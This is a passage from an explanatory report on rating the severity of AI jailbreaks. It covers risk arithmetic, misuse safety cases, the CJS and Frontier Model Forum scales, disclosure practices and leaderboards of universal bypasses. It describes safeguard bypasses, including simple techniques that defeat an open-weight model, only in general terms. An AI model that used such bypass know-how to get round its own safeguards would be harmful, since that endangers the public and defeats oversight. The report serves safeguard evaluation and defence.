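Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if "fix" means blocking one technique, but the extra false alarms are the kind of harm she expected. She later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while adversaries carry on. During the suspension, Mowshowitz had thought that a narrow fix was probably easy but a defence against every bypass was probably impossible. Anthropic delivered a narrow fix and repeated that probably no developer could prevent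 every bypass.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first changes, but both could be true, since testers can find safeguards strong overall and still want a particular gap closed. Neither account comes from a published CAISI assessment.

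The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant bypasses, and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the controls, reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. As they describe it, the letter sets no threshold for how serious a future bypass must be to justify this.

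## Judging severity when both kinds of evidence are in hand

The Fable 5 dispute ended without an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. An estimate has to combine evidence about the safeguards with evidence about the model. The safeguard evidence covers how many attackers get past and how much of the model's usefulness remains when they do. The model evidence covers how much the model would help someone who faced no safeguards.

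Take some invented figures. Suppose 20% of attackers get past the safeguards, the bypassed model keeps 90% of its usefulness, and unrestricted help raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, a gain of 2 percentage points. The model then adds

0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36 percentage points

to the average attacker's chance, or 3.6 extra successes in 1,000 attempts. Ten of the 1,000 would have succeeded anyway. Without safeguards the model would have added 20 successes, so the safeguards prevent 16.4 of them.

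If any factor is zero, the product is zero, but for a different reason each time.

| Factor set to zero | Extra successes | What is true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers who get past | 0 | It is still dangerous, and the danger returns if someone finds a bypass or steals the weights |
| Usefulness that survives the bypass | 0 | Its safeguards failed, but attackers got nothing they could use |
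| Gain from unrestricted help | 0 | Even a bypass that works for everyone adds nothing |

Published results rarely fit these factors exactly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Anthropic's system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt under the safeguards for ordinary users. It blocked none under the looser settings for approved security testers, and the model completed 34.

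Putting 0% and 68% into the formula would not show that the risk is zero, because the 0% comes from runs in which, as far as the article indicates, nobody tried to get past the safeguards. The 68% measures what the model can do, not how much it adds to what an attacker could already do without it.

### What the simple product assumes

The 20% in the example is a share of attackers, so an attack success rate, which is a share of attempts, can't go into the formula unchanged.

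The formula also treats the factors as unrelated, but the people who can find a bypass may be the ones who need the model least. If the 20% who get past the safeguards are experienced and gain only half a percentage point from the model, the model adds 0.09 percentage points, a quarter of the first estimate.

A small drop in a model's accuracy may cause a much larger drop in its usefulness to an attacker. If a project needs twenty correct answers and the bypass spoils one answer in ten, the chance that all twenty are correct is 0.9^20, or about 12%. An attacker who can spot and correct the bad answers will do better, but otherwise the project may fail even though the bypass seems to reduce the model's ability only slightly.

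Setting the bypass rate to zero also leaves whatever help the developer allows.

The largest omission may be the number of people who try. With five attempts a year, the example gives 0.018 extra successes a year, or one about every 56 years. If the model also encouraged five more people to try each year, the extra successes would rise to 0.086 a year, almost five times as many, mostly because the newcomers would have some chance of succeeding even without its help.

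### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A safety case, the structured argument that Google promises to review before some releases, has to account for these complications. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to help with serious harm, so the gain is near zero. Once a model has the ability, the developer needs a control safety case, arguing that the protections keep attackers from using that ability.

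The UK AI Security Institute expects arguments from safeguards to still rely on some claims about inability, such as the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

The institute helped to write the most detailed public example of the second kind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model is dangerous without safeguards and who wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a set limit. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

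The developer first has specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need. Paid testers then try to get those requests answered, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The result is a curve showing how many requests a tester fulfils in a given time. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

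The next step converts that time into risk. Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a source of delay, where the simple product treats them as a gate that some people pass and others don't. Their central equation is

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests an attacker would make per day with an unrestricted model, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading safeguards. Suppose an attacker makes two requests a day and has a 3% chance of success after 60 requests. With an unrestricted model, that takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards for all 60 requests adds 45 days, the attacker needs 75 days to reach the same 3% chance, and an attacker who would give up after two months would not reach it.

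The developer averages the chance of success across attackers, who differ in how long they are willing to work, then multiplies by the expected number of attempts and the damage per success. The risk the model adds is this figure minus the same figure for a world without the model. Unlike the simple product, this method accounts for attackers who give up, but it assumes the number of attempts stays fixed.

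Because people keep finding new bypasses, the developer continues testing after release and promises to correct the deployment within a month of learning that the risk is heading over the limit. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, but it was fast enough in a simulation with example numbers. There, a universal bypass took three months to push the risk over the limit because attackers needed time to use it.

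Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and write that some of its assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious versions of all of them. The case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause great harm, and they leave fast-moving threats, including many cyberattacks, as an open question. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions an alternative for such threats: making society more resilient, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure before attackers reach it.

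The example also helps sort outside reports by how much they should worry a developer. A reporter who gets one answer after an afternoon's work has supplied one point on the curve, and the developer may have assumed worse. A universal bypass posted online could cut the evasion time to almost nothing for everyone who reads it, and should start the one-month clock.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

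A full safety case takes too long to redo for each new bypass. In July 2026, after the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a quicker method, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a technique on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts |
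| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

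The sum of the scores sets the severity level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while help with a basic database attack that common tutorials already explain gets CJS-0.

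Adding the scores is consistent with the earlier example, which multiplied the factors. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before, so the scores behave roughly like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Zero has no logarithm, so it needs a separate rule. If a technique scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is.

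Graders may also use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but not to lower it. They might raise it because the technique produced one extremely dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the weakness soon, or because the technique is more dangerous when combined with other known bypasses.

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in very common logging software. In the example, someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find this flaw. In two versions, the bypass happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the technique scores as severe. In another, the bypass happens today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and the severity level are both zero.

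The model behaves the same way in each version and its safeguards fail the same way; only the attacker's alternatives change. A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader compared. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a low level reflects a weak technique or a strong baseline.

### Later versions and biology

The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it resembles Anthropic's draft, with four similar components scored from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

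Capability gain matters even more in the new version, where it sets a maximum for the rating as well as a minimum. The Forum gives a technique the top gain score of 3 if the bypassed model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as a model without safeguards. Graders can test that directly against a helpful-only model, whereas Anthropic's top score depends on a judgement about what counts as expert-level work.

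Both scales are for cybersecurity, and biology doesn't appear to have a published equivalent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers could draw on standards such as BioTIER when writing rules for grading bypasses, but they don't explain how to rate a bypass with it.

The cyber scale would work poorly in biology because it gives its highest scores for gain to techniques that speed up experts, while the lower biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic concern help for people with basic training. A bypass that turned beginners into competent technicians could score modestly on the cyber scale and still be exactly what those thresholds describe. The baseline is also harder to check in biology. A cyber grader can run older models on the same code in an afternoon, but the nearest biological equivalent is a laboratory trial lasting weeks.

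### Who does the grading

A month after Anthropic published its draft, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained mainly that developers grade reports about their own products, using rules that differ between companies and that outsiders often can't see. Developers also like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful bypass as minor.

A researcher who disagrees may be unable to say so publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's covers even flaws the company has fixed. Other developers offer less. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI evidence of a universal bypass, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

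The rule against lowering a CJS level addresses only part of this complaint. It stops a developer from calculating a high score and then lowering it, but the developer can still give low marks on the axes, and a zero for capability gain ends the scoring.

In the developers' defence, outsiders would struggle to grade a bypass without the helpful-only models, usage records and safeguard details that developers hold. Secrecy is also useful while a technique still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and propose that researchers keep prompts and harmful answers secret but may describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals, and developers to publish how often they overrule the expert.

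For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. Software security has had one, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and could benefit from more outside testing, but the conflict of interest they describe is still real.

They have good reason to support the CJS scale. If a developer publishes its marks on each axis, a critic can dispute a particular mark instead of arguing about whether a bypass was "serious". Anthropic's newer programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 is also more open. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that an independent standards body should still own the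 scale, since people would doubt a developer's own scale just as they would doubt ratings that software vendors maintained themselves.

Resilient Cyber notes that a US government agency stopped basing repair deadlines on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, because it doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. Similarly, the same technique could be harmless in a customer-service chatbot but disastrous in an agent that controls a company's servers. A CJS level describes the technique, so each organisation would have to take its own circumstances into account.

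### When zero gain hides a real weakness

If graders score only a harmless demonstration that older models can match, they will find no gain in capability, and nobody will record whether the bypass technique is broad, public or easy to use.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum replies that a zero means normal policies and standard security ratings can deal with a bypass, not that the bypass is harmless or that a company should ignore it. That is reasonable for a technique that really adds nothing, but it doesn't help if graders have underestimated the technique.

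The better remedy is to score the technique on harder tasks, rather than on what the tester chose to show, and to compare the results with those of a helpful-only model. Graders should fill in the other three axes even when the gain is zero, so the finding is easy to reopen. Until someone runs the harder tests, "gain unknown" would be more accurate than zero.

### When every rival can be bypassed

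Anthropic's first outline of the scale, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, counts weaker AI models among the existing tools. Once the safeguards on several capable models are easy to bypass, each company can therefore argue that its own model adds little to what the others already provide, as it could in an uplift study that used competitors' models as the baseline.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 2.8% with a bypassed rival model and 3% with the model under review. The model adds 0.2 percentage points compared with the rival, but 2 points compared with no AI. If five companies have similar models, each can truthfully report that its own adds very little compared with the others, even though together they have almost tripled the attacker's chance of success.

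Cybersecurity may already be approaching this situation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so its capabilities are now part of the baseline. A bypass of Claude that gave access only to the same capabilities would get a lower score today than it would have in June.

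One reply is that the small figure is correct for this decision, since a company with limited staff should first fix the bypasses that give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the related point that the security of the ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest leading models that attackers can reach.

A rival model belongs in the baseline only if attackers can use it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the same search found 448 universal bypasses for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if all four models had the same abilities, on this evidence a developer could reasonably include Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the baseline, but not the other two.

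Neither reply accounts for the 2 points that the companies have jointly added. To capture them, graders need to report two gains, one over the tools available now and one over the tools available on a fixed date. Companies can use the gain over current tools to decide which bypass to repair first, and governments can use the gain since the fixed date to see how much AI has changed the threat.

A scale can also leave out the baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, used in a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores a technique higher if it affects more companies and models, works on more subjects and produces more dangerous answers. A technique that defeated every leading model would therefore score well on this measure, but its capability gain on the CJS scale might be low for the same reason. 0DIN's score can also be high even when the answers are available in any library.

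### What reporters and developers should state

Most of these disagreements are easier to settle if each side gives the same few facts. Reporters can fill in most of their column using an ordinary user account, and developers can fill in theirs without revealing how the bypass works.

| Item | The reporter or tester should state | The developer should state in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The product, version and date, and whether a fallback model answered | Which model its records show, and whether people can still use it |
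| Layer passed | Whether the model refused the plain request, and which safeguards were on | Which layer failed, and whether monitoring caught the exchange |
| Breadth | How many requests they tried, how they chose them, and how many worked | What happened when its staff tried the technique on harder tasks |
| Effort | The attempts, hours, money and skill it took, including failures | How long the technique kept working after the company learned of it |
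| Comparison answers | What a search engine and an older model gave for the same questions | Which models it compared, with how many attempts and how much guidance |
| Developer's determination | Whether the company treats the model as over a threshold, and whether only as a precaution | What evidence supports that decision, and whether it has changed |
| Promise at issue | The exact sentence in the framework or public claim | Whether it accepts that reading, and how it meets the promise |

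Suppose a reporter asks the current version of a chatbot 40 questions about a toxin. The chatbot refuses all 40 when asked plainly but answers 31 when the reporter uses a technique that took two days to find. Specialists who don't know where the answers came from rate them 7 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for answers from last year's free model. As a precaution, the developer treats the chatbot as over its biological threshold, and it has promised classifiers at least as robust as an earlier version's.

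The reporter can write that the safeguards failed on 31 of 40 questions and ask the developer to show that the earlier classifiers would have done no better. The answers don't support a headline that the new model puts a weapon within a beginner's reach. The developer can fairly reply that the answers were hardly better than what people could already get, but it still has to explain the 31 failures.
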